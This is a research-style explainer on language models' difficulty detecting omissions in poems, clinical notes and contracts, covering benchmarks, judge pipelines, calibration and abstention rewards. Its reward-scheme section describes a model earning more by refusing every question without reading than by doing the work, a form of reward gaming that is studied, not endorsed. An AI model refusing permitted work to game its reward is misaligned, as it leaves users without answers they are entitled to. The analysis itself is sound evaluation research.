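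Longer poems were harder even below 5,000 tokens. Length accounted for about 55% of the variation in scores on poems, but 19% on numbers and 8% on pull requests.

Reasoning before answering raised the average scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet by only 7.9% in relative terms, and used about 8,000 extra tokens per case. Gemini generated 5.7 tokens of reasoning for every token of the original document. Fu and colleagues suspect that models were reconstructing the document to find what was missing.

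Marking each gap with a placeholder that read "missing line" produced the largest gains. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average without reasoning rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, GPT-4.1 mini's from 35.5% to 52.1%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2% to 62.1%. A row of underscores also helped, but less.

### How a later model scores

AbsenceBench's leaderboard, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, lists only the original 14 models. *Croissant Tasks* (2026) reports that a later model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on numbers. That paper proposes a standard format for describing benchmarks and used AbsenceBench to try it out.

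The rerun covered 3,278 cases under different conditions from the original. On the first attempt, F1 scores across all cases combined were only 71% and 59% for two sets of prompts. They rose to 96% and 92% after the researchers split the work into smaller batches and repeated the batches that failed checks. The model dates from 2025, so the leading models of late 2026 may do better.

Pull requests remained hard, with scores of 45% using the original prompts and 23% using more general ones. With the original prompts, Claude Sonnet 4 listed 99.9% of the missing lines, but its lists averaged 13 lines when fewer than four were missing, so only 29% of the lines it listed were actually missing.

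Those extra lines are missed mentions, because the model said the copy lacked lines that it contained. If Claude Sonnet 4 couldn't perceive gaps, we would expect it to leave missing lines off the list instead. A lawyer who asked it to compare a contract with the firm's template might get a list of every deleted clause, along with many clauses that were still in the contract.

### The argument from missing positions

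Fu and colleagues offer a hypothesis about attention to explain their results. Step by step, it goes like this:

1. A model draws on a text through attention, which gives weight to positions in that text.
2. A removed line has no position in the edited copy, so it has no key for a query to match.
3. The model therefore can't attend to the omission and has to infer it from the lines that remain.
4. That inference is harder than finding a line that is present, so models do worse on omissions than on insertions.

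The missing line has no position in the edited copy, but it does have one in the original, which is also in the prompt. The model can't tell which lines are missing while reading the original, because each position draws only on earlier text and the copy comes later. After reading both, it can take each original line in turn and look for it in the copy. Each check is a search for known words, which models do well. A model that writes out these checks has to write out most of the document, which would explain why reasoning takes so many tokens.

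A model can also detect a gap from the lines after it. If line 12 comes straight after line 10 in the copy, a model reading line 12 can attend to the original, where line 11 stood between them. Models may do some of this comparison as they read. When Fu and colleagues moved the main instructions from before the two versions to after them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on poems fell from 78.8% to 66.1%, perhaps because the model didn't learn how the two versions were related until it had read both.

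The gains from placeholders are only weak evidence for the attention explanation, because a placeholder gives the model something to attend to but also shows it where the gap is. The model then only has to find the preceding line in the original and copy the next one. A placeholder would help a person comparing two poems in the same way. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of models that grade clinical notes, accepts the attention explanation but points out that a grader can't use placeholders, because it would have to know where the gap is before inserting one.

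GPT-4.1 mini still scored only 50% on poems when placeholders marked every gap, so the lack of a marked position can't fully explain its difficulty.

Two further tests could show whether a placeholder helps by giving the gap a position in the text or by revealing its location. The first would put a note at the top of the prompt saying that a line is missing after line 10, with no mark in the poem itself. If the note helps as much as a placeholder, knowing the location is what matters. The second would put an identical marker between every pair of lines, which gives every gap a position without revealing which markers hide a missing line. If that helps, it would support the argument that absence is hard to detect because missing text has no position.

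A rival explanation, which doesn't involve attention, is that missing items are hard to search for. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes finding them as a blind search in an open space, and a human reviewer would face the same difficulty. In that paper, models with 7 to 14 billion parameters reviewed lists of acceptable answers and caught wrong entries six to seven times as often as missing ones. The models did propose additions, but when two entries were missing, they recovered only 10–15% of them.

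An existence question largely avoids that difficulty. "Does the agreement contain a non-compete?" specifies what to look for, so the model can compare each passage with it. In Eliav's test, Gemini 3.5 Flash could tell stated facts from unstated ones in texts of up to 64,000 tokens, so attention doesn't make recognising absence impossible.

### Whether a failed match leaves a signal

A head that finds no match still outputs something, and later layers could learn to recognise that output. One possible mechanism is the attention sink, a position, often the first token, that receives a large share of many heads' weight regardless of its content. A sink could act as a default that collects the weight when no other token is relevant. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) instead treats sinks as a drawback, because the weight they take isn't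 available to useful tokens.

Suppose the sink scores 8, the passage asked about would score 10, and everything else scores 0. The formula then gives these weights:

| Other positions | On the passage, if present | On the sink, if the passage is present | On the sink, if it is absent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 85% | 11% | 75% |
| 100,000 | 18% | 2.4% | 2.9% |

In the short text, the sink's weight rises from 11% to 75% when the passage is absent, which would be a clear signal of "not found". In the long text, it barely changes. The output still differs, because the passage contributes 18% of it when present and nothing when absent, but background text dominates in both cases. Dilution therefore weakens the evidence of absence as well as presence. A real model has many heads and layers that could compensate, and a sink's score may not stay the same in both cases.

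Researchers who have looked inside models have mostly studied how they find information that is present, not how they detect its absence. Gao and colleagues measured the attention heads that find an answer, but only in texts that contained it. Lu and colleagues trained probes that could tell where an item was in a list, but every list contained the item. Fu and colleagues call for studies of the mechanism behind their results.

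Such a study could use pairs of agreements that differ by one clause and train a probe to detect from the model's activations whether the clause is present. The probe would need to be tested on kinds of clause it wasn't trained on, since it might otherwise detect only the wording of particular clauses. If the probe was right when the model wrongly answered "yes", the activations would contain information about the absence that the model didn't use in its answer. If the probe was also wrong, and more often in longer documents, dilution would be the better explanation.

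### How near-matches add up

Length could also cause false confirmations by simple repetition. Suppose an agreement has n passages, none of which is a non-compete, and the model has a probability p of taking any one of them for a non-compete. If the chances are independent, it judges all n passages correctly with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one false match is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

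If a model misjudges one passage in a thousand (p = 0.001) and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is about 5% for 50 passages, 39% for 500 and 99% for 5,000, so the same model would seem reliable on a short contract and nearly useless on a large file.

The model could compensate by requiring a closer match before answering "yes". To keep the false-match rate at 5% with 500 passages, p has to fall to 0.0001. But a stricter cutoff also excludes some real non-competes. The table shows the size of this effect, calculated with the normal-curve model from signal detection theory, for a language model that recognises a real clause 95% of the time at the original cutoff.

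| Passages | False match, same cutoff | Real clause recognised, same cutoff | False match, stricter cutoff | Real clause recognised, stricter cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 5% | 95% | 5% | 95% |
| 500 | 39% | 95% | 5% | 85% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 95% | 5% | 68% |

The same increase in length can thus produce more false confirmations in one model and more missed mentions in another. This may partly explain why some models in Roig's study fabricated far more at 200,000 tokens, while those in Eliav's declined to answer more and more questions that the text did answer.

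The passages aren't independent, though, so the formula usually overestimates the risk. If 500 passages consist of 50 clauses that each appear in ten leases, a model that misreads a clause once will probably misread it all ten times. The risk is then closer to the 5% for 50 passages than to 39%. The formula also overestimates the average risk when p varies between questions. If half the questions have no near-match anywhere and p is 0.002 for the rest, the average p is still 0.001, but the average risk at 500 passages is 32% and can never exceed 50%. The formula can underestimate the risk if p rises with document length, because the model gives each passage less attention and judges it less accurately.

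Roig's figures don't fit the simple formula. GLM 4.6 fabricated on 7% of probes at 32K, so the formula predicts 25% at 128K and 37% at 200K. The actual rates were 14% and 70%. For the 11 models tested at all three lengths, the median rate was 23% at 32K, so the formula predicts 65% at 128K and 81% at 200K. The actual medians were 22% and 41%. One reason may be that some probes concern a single lease, so adding leases adds few passages that the model ought to consider.

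Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, prove a result that connects the two explanations. They assume that the scores of competing passages vary randomly and independently, and that the right passage's score has an upper limit. As the number of competing passages grows, it becomes almost certain that one will score high enough to take the attention weight from the right passage, and accuracy falls towards a minimum. They acknowledge that scores in real models are not independent.

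Their own test of GPT-4o is too small to confirm the curve. They hid one fact in text from a novel, along with several decoys that gave other values in similar wording. GPT-4o answered all ten trials correctly with 100 sentences, then eight out of ten with 300, 500 and 1,000. With so few trials, both the drop and the plateau could be due to chance. The near-match formula also predicts a plateau if the number of decoys stayed about the same as the text grew, because ordinary sentences from a novel have a p of almost zero. At each of the three longer lengths, both wrong answers were decoy values. Since the fact was always in the text, these errors were wrong choices between matches, not false confirmations.

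An experiment by Gao and colleagues suggests that near-matches are not all that matters. They tested two small models on texts cut from 131,000 tokens to 47,000 by removing either near-matches or random passages. Accuracy improved about equally. Removing random passages left all the near-matches in place, so the counting formula predicts no improvement. The attention formula doesn't easily explain the gain either, if random passages compete as weakly as filler does. Removing near-matches was clearly better only when almost none remained.

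It is also hard to predict which passages a model will confuse. Ghaffari and colleagues gave models 300 records, about 20,000 tokens in all, and asked for a fact from one of them. Claude Sonnet 4 was always right when the other records were unrelated filler, but 89% right when they followed the same template as the target and named different people or things. Its accuracy returned to 100% when the other names shared the target's surname, although those might seem easier to confuse. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern, but the differences were smaller and could be due to chance. A hundred leases written from one template could therefore be riskier to search than a longer file of unrelated contracts.

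## Asking a model what is missing from a text

A closed question, such as "Does the note mention the penicillin allergy?", names the thing to look for. To answer an open question, such as "Is anything missing?", a model has to work out what the note ought to contain and then check for each item. It also needs a standard for judging omissions, such as a transcript of the consultation, because every note leaves something out.

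Doctors increasingly use AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note. In three published audits, omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in such notes. The usual safeguard is a judge, a second model that reads the transcript and the note and flags problems. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, August 2026) tests whether judges notice omissions. Fox works at Composo, which sells evaluation software, and the team designed one of the methods the paper recommends. The team has published its test notes, prompts and most of the judges' answers.

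### Notes with one fact removed

The team needed notes that definitely lacked a known fact. It could not use clinicians' own notes as the standard, because all 98 that it audited differed from their transcripts in ways that could affect care. These notes averaged 7 to 11 such differences each, depending on the collection.

A model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing any note, and other models audited the list. People had already written their own lists for 27 consultations, and the method recovered 646 of the 650 facts on them. The team used the model's lists to correct the clinicians' notes, then made flawed copies of the corrected notes, each with one fact removed, added or altered.

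Removing a fact was harder than adding one, because clinical notes repeat facts. Of 1,791 facts the team located in the corrected notes, 32% appeared in more than one place. The team tried 126 times to delete every trace of a fact, and a panel of two models accepted only 71 of the resulting notes. Of the 55 rejected notes, 29 still contained the fact in some form and 28 no longer read naturally. In an earlier version of the test, the checker rejected a note because its conclusion still included "No clinical signs of pulmonary oedema today". Some attempts failed because the target combined several facts, such as a patient's whole medical and surgical history.

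The final test had 293 notes with an omission, 202 with an added or altered fact, and 112 corrected notes for comparison. In 150 of the omissions, the fact was completely gone; in 86, part of it remained; and in 57, it still appeared elsewhere in the note.

### What the judges noticed

Fox and colleagues built eight judges by combining three choices. Some judges checked only whether the transcript supported the note, while others also checked whether the note left out anything important. Each judge gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and it answered either once or eight times, with the eight answers combined.

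The main measure was paired discrimination, the share of pairs in which the judge rated the flawed note below its corrected version, with ties counted as half. Random guessing would score 0.50. The eight judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts and between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

A clinic never has a corrected version of a note to compare it with, so it is more practical to test judges on one note at a time. One yes/no judge that checked for completeness flagged 40% of the notes with omissions, but it also flagged 32% of the corrected ones. The judge that did best on the paired measure flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the corrected ones.

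The notes with added or altered facts came from an earlier round of construction, so the two kinds of error are not perfectly matched, but the gap grew slightly when the team counted only the newly built omissions. The choice of model matters more, because all eight judges used one GPT model with step-by-step reasoning switched off. A Gemini model, which could not run without reasoning, showed the same gap between omissions and other errors, but one of its two designs flagged about 20% of the notes with omissions and at most 3.6% of the corrected ones.

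DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*. When asked whether medical chatbots' answers were complete, models separated complete from incomplete answers little better than chance. When a model and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they named the same main omission only 24.6% of the time. A model can therefore be right that something is missing but wrong about what it is.

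### Rewording, voting and automatic rewriting

A judge's operating point is its detection rate (the share of flawed notes it flags) and its false-alarm rate (the share of corrected notes it flags). Most of the changes Fox and colleagues tried raised or lowered both rates together, which shifts the judge's criterion (how readily it flags a note) but does little to improve its d' (how well it distinguishes flawed notes from corrected ones). Telling judges to check for completeness raised detection from 1–10% to 5–42%, but it also raised false alarms from 1.5–9% to 6–32%. Asking for a score instead of a yes or no lowered both rates. Combining eight answers added only about 0.04 to paired discrimination.

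One change to the wording of the instructions for Composo's own judge did better. The instructions had said that omissions are not errors. Deleting that line did not help, but replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised the share of omissions detected from 16% to 26%, while the share of corrected notes wrongly flagged stayed at 12%.

The team also used GEPA, a program that tests a prompt on examples, has a model study the mistakes and rewrite the prompt, and keeps the rewrites that score better. One rewrite expanded the prompt from 564 characters to 3,183, all of it sensible clinical advice. It gained 5.2 points of paired discrimination on the 20 consultations used to select it, but scored 2.3 points below the original prompt on 47 new ones.

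Fox and colleagues explain these failures with AbsenceBench's argument about missing positions, but the results don't depend on that argument. A judge told to be stricter, or asked eight times, still has no particular fact to look for, so it can only become more or less likely to object.

### Turning one open question into many closed ones

The repair gives the judge particular facts to look for. Fox and colleagues' version, which they call a pipeline, works in four steps:

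1. A model reads the transcript, without the note, and lists the clinically important facts. It finds about 39 per consultation.
2. Another model removes duplicates and facts that the transcript doesn't support, and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral. A drug allergy is critical, for example.
3. A model checks the note for each fact and says whether it is there. The pipeline checks again before accepting that a fact is absent.
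4. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The last step matters because a single missing fact hardly changes an average. Notes with an omission covered 92.9% of the listed facts on average, and corrected notes covered 95.3%. In a test on 47 consultations, flagging notes with low coverage caught 7.6% of the omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% with the same number of false alarms.

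The other version used one of GEPA's rewritten prompts, which had the judge list the transcript's facts and check them one by one. The judge couldn't do this within its original limit of 1,024 tokens, but the prompt began to work when the team raised the limit to 12,000 and switched reasoning on. With this setup, the judge gives corrected notes a score of 10 nearly every time, so the team flagged any note that scored lower in at least two of three runs.

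The table compares both versions with three of the original judges. The d' values follow from the two rates.

| Judge | Detection | False alarms | d' |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checks support only, yes/no, asked once | 9.6% | 8.9% | 0.04 |
| Also checks completeness, yes/no, asked once | 40.3% | 31.8% | 0.23 |
| Also checks completeness, score, asked eight times | 8.3% | 6.5% | 0.13 |
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 1.24 |
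| GEPA's prompt with room to reason | 36.9% | 6.2% | 1.20 |

GEPA's prompt and the pipeline are about equally good at telling which notes are missing a fact, but the prompt flags notes more readily. The d' values are rough because they rest on three and seven false alarms among 112 notes. The prompt costs about 5 cents per note and the pipeline 45 cents, but the pipeline identifies the missing fact, while the prompt returns only a score.

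With either version, an unflagged note can't be assumed to be free of omissions. If 30% of notes had an omission like those in the test, about 25% of the notes the pipeline did not flag would still have one.

Most of the improvement comes from the closed questions. When the team gave an ordinary judge the pipeline's list but still asked for one overall score, paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. Asking for a separate answer on each fact raised it to 0.79.

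The pipeline may do well because it resembles the method used to build the test. A cruder fact-by-fact judge with different prompts scored about the same, which weakens that explanation. A physician reviewed ten cases where the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which answer came from which, and sided with the pipeline every time, but the physician was one of the paper's authors.

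Omissions are harder to detect in real notes. On 261 notes from commercial scribes, the pipeline flagged 52% of those with a verified omission and 22% of those in which reviewers found no fault. GEPA's prompt flagged 85% and 44%, respectively. Some of these false alarms may be real omissions that reviewers missed. With a new cutoff that gave a 5% false alarm rate, the prompt detected 32% of the notes with omissions, so a clinic would have to set the cutoff using its own notes.

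### A fact that survives elsewhere

The pipeline and GEPA's prompt both fail when the note still states the removed fact elsewhere. Of 57 such notes, the pipeline flagged none and GEPA's prompt flagged four, about as many as its false-alarm rate would produce.

Suppose a note's allergy list no longer mentions penicillin, but the treatment plan says the doctor chose another antibiotic because of the allergy. A model asked whether the note mentions the penicillin allergy should say yes, but the next doctor may read only the allergy list. In 55 of the 61 such notes the team built, the remaining statement was under a different heading from the deleted statement.

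The closed answer is correct in these cases, but the question is too broad. Asking "Does the allergy list include penicillin?" would show the omission. Fox and colleagues suggest scoring each section separately but have not tested this.

Checking a list of facts also does little to catch invented ones, because a note with an invented examination finding can still contain every fact on the list. The pipeline's coverage score reached only 0.66 on added or altered facts, so it should be used alongside an ordinary judge.

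### Finding what a list lacks

If the list of facts is incomplete, the pipeline never checks for the missing ones. A model can review the list, but the small models in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (August 2026) mostly overlooked missing entries. In the same study, Chen, Chen and colleagues gave a stronger model, GPT-5.1, lists of words that were supposed to satisfy a rule, such as containing a double letter, along with all 15 candidate words. The model could therefore have found any missing entry by checking each candidate. Some lists were correct, some had two wrong words added, and some had two correct words removed. The researchers did the same with lists of synonyms, but without showing the candidates.

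GPT-5.1 seemed fairly good at both tasks, but it also added words to more than half of the lists that were already correct. The researchers therefore subtracted from each task's score the share of correct lists that received the same kind of edit.

| Planted error | Caught | Same kind of edit on correct lists | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong word, simple rule | 94% | 64% | +30 points |
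| Missing word, simple rule | 64% | 54% | +9 points |
| Wrong synonym | 86% | 65% | +20 points |
| Missing synonym | 57% | 84% | −27 points |

The 9-point difference could be due to chance. But the correction is harsh, since it compares restoring the particular missing words with adding any word. GPT-5.1 restored missing synonyms 57% of the time, which random additions would rarely achieve, yet its corrected score is below zero. The reference dictionary also lacks some real synonyms, so some of the "unneeded" additions were right. Wrong entries were easier to catch than missing ones with or without the correction, so that ordering is more secure.

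A reviewer who can always tell whether an item belongs on a list may still fail to complete the list. They can remove every wrong entry, but they have to think of a missing item before they can judge it. Two lists that differ only in items the reviewer never considers will look equally complete. Knowing that there should be 12 entries would let the reviewer see that a list of 11 is short, but not which item is missing.

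A model can overcome this when a short rule defines the list. With reasoning on, GPT-5.1's F1 score for listing the words that satisfy a rule rose from 67% to 98%. No short rule defines what belongs in a clinical note, but past notes offer some guidance. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on clinicians' summaries of 3,500 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in a patient's record a clinician would cover. For a new admission, a language model then checks whether the summary covers each of the 100 highest-ranked sentences. Two clinicians each reviewed ten suspected omissions in each of 25 summaries. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 when a language model had judged which sentences were important.

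The top 100 sentences in those lists still included only about half of the sentences that the clinicians' summaries reflected. Lin and colleagues did not measure how many omissions their method missed, because clinicians would have had to read about 580 sentences per admission. A language model's closed answers about whether a summary covered a sentence agreed with each of two clinicians about 70% of the time, while the clinicians agreed with each other 81% of the time.

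Checking for a longer list of facts can cause more false alarms. Fox and colleagues tried a cruder fact-by-fact judge that checked about 62 facts per consultation. It flagged 98.7% of the corrected notes, because good notes leave out minor details. When the pipeline also responded to missing facts graded "supporting", it caught 59% of omissions but flagged 36% of corrected notes.

### A contract checklist

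Suppose a distribution agreement should have 30 terms but lacks three: a cap on the supplier's liability, a duty to carry insurance, and a term on what happens to unsold stock when the agreement ends. The lawyer's checklist has 29 questions, none of them about unsold stock.

| Checklist question | What the agreement says | Model's answer | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Must the distributor carry insurance? | Nothing | No | The lawyer learns of the omission |
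| Is the supplier's liability capped? | The supplier is not liable for lost profits | Yes | A near-match hides the omission |
| Is there a non-compete? | The distributor shall not "sell similar goods made by others" | No | False alarm |
| Is there a notice period for termination? | 60 days, but only in a schedule on payments | Yes | Correct, but the termination section has a gap |
| No question on unsold stock | Nothing | None | Nobody looks for the omission |

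In this search, a model fails to report a missing term when it falsely confirms that the term is there, and it raises a false alarm when it overlooks a term that is present. A model with a hit rate of 95% and a false-confirmation rate of 20% would, on average, report 1.6 of the two missing terms on the checklist and wrongly report 1.4 of the 27 present terms as missing. If its errors were independent, it would answer all 29 questions correctly only about 16% of the time. A model with a hit rate of 80% and a false-confirmation rate of 5% would report an average of 1.9 of the two missing terms, along with 5.4 false alarms.

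A better model would improve these figures, but even 29 correct answers would tell the lawyer nothing about the unsold stock.

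## Calibrated claims of absence and how models are trained to make them

When a model answers "no" to a checklist question, the lawyer has to decide whether to rely on that answer or search the agreement by hand. The model's stated confidence would help if it were calibrated, meaning that it matched how often the model is right. If a calibrated model makes absence claims with 90% confidence, 90% of them are true.

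A model can be calibrated without reading the documents. If 10% of a firm's contracts lack a governing-law clause, a model that reports a 10% chance of absence for every contract is perfectly calibrated, but it can't tell which ones lack the clause. A useful absence claim also depends on how well the model distinguishes present items from absent ones, which d' measures.

### The probability that a "no" is right

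The chance that a "no" is right depends on the hit rate h, the false-confirmation rate f and the prior p, which is the share of similar documents that contain the item. A "no" is right when the item is absent and the model doesn't falsely confirm it. It is wrong when the item is present and the model misses it. Bayes' rule gives the share of "no" answers that are right:

P(absent | "no") = (1 − f)(1 − p) / [(1 − f)(1 − p) + (1 − h)p]

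Suppose a clause appears in 900 of 1,000 contracts, and a model has a hit rate of 70% and a false-confirmation rate of 5%. It misses the clause in 270 of the 900 contracts that have it and correctly reports its absence in 95 of the 100 that don't. Only 95 of its 365 "no" answers, or about 26%, are right, so a contract that gets a "no" is still more likely than not to contain the clause.

The same model does much better on rarer clauses. The last three rows use the counts from Tekin's 102 contracts.

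| Clause | Contracts that contain it | "No" answers that are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The example above | 90% | 26% |
| Governing law | 81% | 42% |
| Non-compete | 23% | 92% |
| Most-favoured-nation | 3% | 99% |

Training a model only to stop inventing clauses will hardly improve its claims that a common clause is absent. Even with no false confirmations, only 27% of the model's "no" answers about the common clause would be right. To reach 90%, the model would need a hit rate of almost 99%.

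The lawyer has to estimate the prior from knowledge of similar contracts. The hit rate has to come from a test with similarly worded questions and texts of similar length, because wording and length both affect how often a model misses content.

### Stated confidence

Researchers often measure calibration by grouping answers by stated confidence, taking the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps. For the four models in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the average gap was between 16 and 27 percentage points. Replacing each stated confidence with the accuracy observed at that level on a separate set of questions cut the gap to about 3 points or less. In *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026), the same kind of correction reduced the gap on general-knowledge questions from 62 points to 3. The correction keeps answers in the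 same order of confidence, so it can't help a model that is no more confident when right than when wrong.

These figures are about confidence in answers, and confidence in an absence claim is harder to test. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) instructed fourteen models to report a confidence of 0 whenever they gave no factual answer. Depending on the model, 7% to 80% of abstentions came with a 0. Otherwise, most models reported 1, and some reported values such as 0.95. These nonzero values probably express confidence in the decision to abstain. The researchers left them out of the calibration score because there was no answer for them to refer to.

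The answer "I could not find a non-compete clause (95% confident)" is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean there is a 95% chance the agreement has none, or that the model is 95% sure it was right not to name one. A tester can avoid the problem by always asking for the probability that the agreement contains the clause. Published calibration tests rarely do this for long documents.

A correction fitted to contracts would need many labelled examples of both present and absent clauses. Checking a 90% confidence level to within five points takes about 140 claims made at that level. In Tekin's 102 contracts, only nine of the 41 kinds of clause are present in at least 30 contracts and absent from at least 30. Settings chosen on one batch of contracts can also perform differently on the next. Tekin's cutoffs were set to recover 90% of the labelled passages, but recovered 82% on the 102 test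 contracts.

### Why ordinary tests reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Adam Kalai of OpenAI and three colleagues, attributes much of the problem to how people grade models. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while abstaining earns none. If two models know the same amount and only one admits uncertainty, the one that guesses instead gets the higher score. Nine of the ten popular tests that the paper examines use this scoring, and the tenth gives partial credit.

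The best guess about whether a document mentions something depends on how common such mentions are in similar documents. A model that can't find a clause in a contract scores best by answering "yes" if nearly all contracts have that clause and "no" if few do. Training on such scores could therefore bias the model towards either answer, depending on the mix of questions.

Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with nothing for "I don't know". If the model's chance of being right is c, answering pays on average

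c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when c(1 − t) > (1 − c)t, which simplifies to c > t. A penalty of 1 point makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, 3 points above 75%, and 9 points above 90%. The paper prints 2 points for 75%, but its formula gives 3. Under the proposal, testers also state the threshold in the question, so that one model can do well at every threshold.

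Stating the threshold doesn't ensure that a model follows it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested twelve versions of four small open models on general-knowledge questions. At a threshold of 75%, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one point. Larger models may do better. Moon reports that four frontier models in a 2026 test by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 75% and 90% they all scored lower than a model that always abstains.

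Moon also applied the threshold outside the model. A program asked each model how likely its answer was to be correct, recalibrated that estimate on labelled questions, and released the answer only if the recalibrated estimate exceeded the threshold. The share of questions answered fell from 46% at a threshold of 50% to 4% at 90%, as it should. When the method was calibrated on one set of trivia questions and tested on another, it could score worse than abstaining on every question.

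### "Present", "absent" and "cannot tell"

Because an absence claim can be wrong and an abstention can't, a model asked about a document needs three replies. The penalty rule extends to them. Let q be the probability that the clause is present. If a right "present" or "absent" earns one point, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) and "cannot tell" earns nothing, the best policy is

- "present" if q is above t
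- "absent" if q is below 1 − t
- "cannot tell" in between

In the example of the clause that 90% of contracts contain, there is still a 74% chance that the clause is present after the model has searched and found nothing. With a threshold of 90%, "absent" would score −6.4 on average and "present" −1.6, so the model should reply "cannot tell". A tester might set a higher penalty for a wrong "absent" than for a wrong "present", because "absent" gives the lawyer no page to check.

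Many graders treat "absent" and "cannot tell" as the same refusal, as Eliav's scoring did for absent facts. This can teach a model to refuse without reading. Suppose half the agreements in a training set contain a particular clause. One model replies "I can't find that" to every question, while another reads each agreement and is right 90% of the time, whether or not the clause is there. On the agreements without the clause, the first model scores 100% and the second scores 90%.

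| What earns a reward | Refuses without reading | Reads, 90% right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 for any refusal, 1 for finding the clause | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1 for a refusal if the clause is absent, 1 for finding it if present | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 1 for a right "present" or "absent", −3 for a wrong one, 0 for "cannot tell" | 0.00 | 0.60 |

Under the first scheme, a model scores higher by refusing every question than by reading the document. The second scheme favours a model that reads, but it gives "I can't find that" the same score whether the model has checked two pages or the whole file. Under the third, a model earns points on absent clauses only by claiming that they are absent, and it loses points if it says a clause is absent when it is present.

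Even the third scheme makes reading worthwhile only if the model can't reliably guess the answer from how often the clause appears in the training set. If 90% of the agreements lack the clause, a model that says "absent" without reading also earns 0.60.

Before answering "no", a model also has to account for whether the text it has read covers everything the question asks about. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, built 2,500 pairs of cases with the same question and listed facts but different coverage. One question asks whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title. If none of the listed titles contains the phrase and the list is the official index of the whole conference, the right answer is "no". If the same titles are the top 20 results of a keyword search, the right answer is "unknown". It is also "unknown" if the index is complete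 but covers only the main track.

Given no special instructions, Gemma-4-12B answered with a firm "no" in 76% of the cases where the evidence was incomplete, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 41% and Qwen3.5-9B in 37%. Telling a model to prefer "unknown" when in doubt mostly replaced one error with another. Compared with stating the rule alone, it cut Qwen's unjustified "no" answers from 27% to 13% but raised its unnecessary "unknown" answers from 13% to 31%. The models did worst when only the type of source implied that a list was partial, which they recognised at most 28% of the time in the four main conditions. A lawyer faces this problem when a tool passes the model a few retrieved extracts from an agreement, because the extracts don't state how much of it is missing.

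### Learning from examples

Developers first taught models to recognize missing answers by training them on examples of both answerable and unanswerable questions. Systems built for SQuAD 2.0 learned to score "no answer" and compared that score with the scores of phrases in the paragraph. Some added a verifier, a second model that checked whether the paragraph supported the chosen phrase and could reject it.

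How much a verifier helps depends on how accurately it reads the document. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, trained a small verifier to judge whether long passages answered questions about dates and periods, such as who someone was married to from 1966 to 1967. Using the verifier to reject answers from a larger model raised that model's exact-match score on the easier questions from 8.9% to 11.4%, only slightly above the 11.2% it would have scored by replying "No Answer" to every question.

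Reinforcement learning has since become the main method. The model writes several replies to the same question, a program scores them, and training makes the replies that beat the group's average more likely. If a wrong answer and an abstention both score 0, training doesn't favor abstaining over answering wrongly. *TruthRL* (2025) fixes this by scoring a correct answer +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. *TIAR* (2026) points out that under these scores, answering beats abstaining whenever the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct, because the average reward for answering is 2c − 1, where c is the probability of being correct. This is Kalai's rule with a penalty of one point, and its threshold is too low for a lawyer who wants to be 90% sure.

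### Abstain-R1

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a three-billion-parameter model to decline unanswerable questions and explain what was missing. In contract review, an answer of this kind would be "The agreement refers to Annex C, which is not in the file" rather than just "I don't know."

The model first learned from 4,600 worked examples, which DeepSeek-V3 wrote for questions in mathematics, reading comprehension, medicine and other fields. It then went through reinforcement learning on 50,000 paired maths problems. About 30% of the problems it saw were unanswerable. In one, for example, the model must find the value of x² + y, but y is never defined. The model earned a point for the correct format, plus the following rewards.

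| Reply | Problem has an answer | Problem has no answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", with the right explanation | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know", without it | −1 | 0.3 |

A small verifier model compared each explanation with a reference. This reward differs from Kalai's rule in that, on a problem that has an answer, a wrong guess loses no points and a refusal loses one. The model therefore learns to refuse when a question appears to have no answer, and to guess when an answer appears to exist but the model can't work it out. Applied to contracts, such a reward would encourage the response "the agreement doesn't say" but discourage "I may have missed it".

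The next table shows results on the researchers' own test of about 2,900 questions. The d' column, calculated from the two refusal rates, measures how well each model separates unanswerable questions from answerable ones.

| Model | Declines unanswerable | Declines answerable | Accuracy on answerable | d' |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model (Qwen2.5 3B) | 9.4% | 18.8% | 48.8% | −0.43 |
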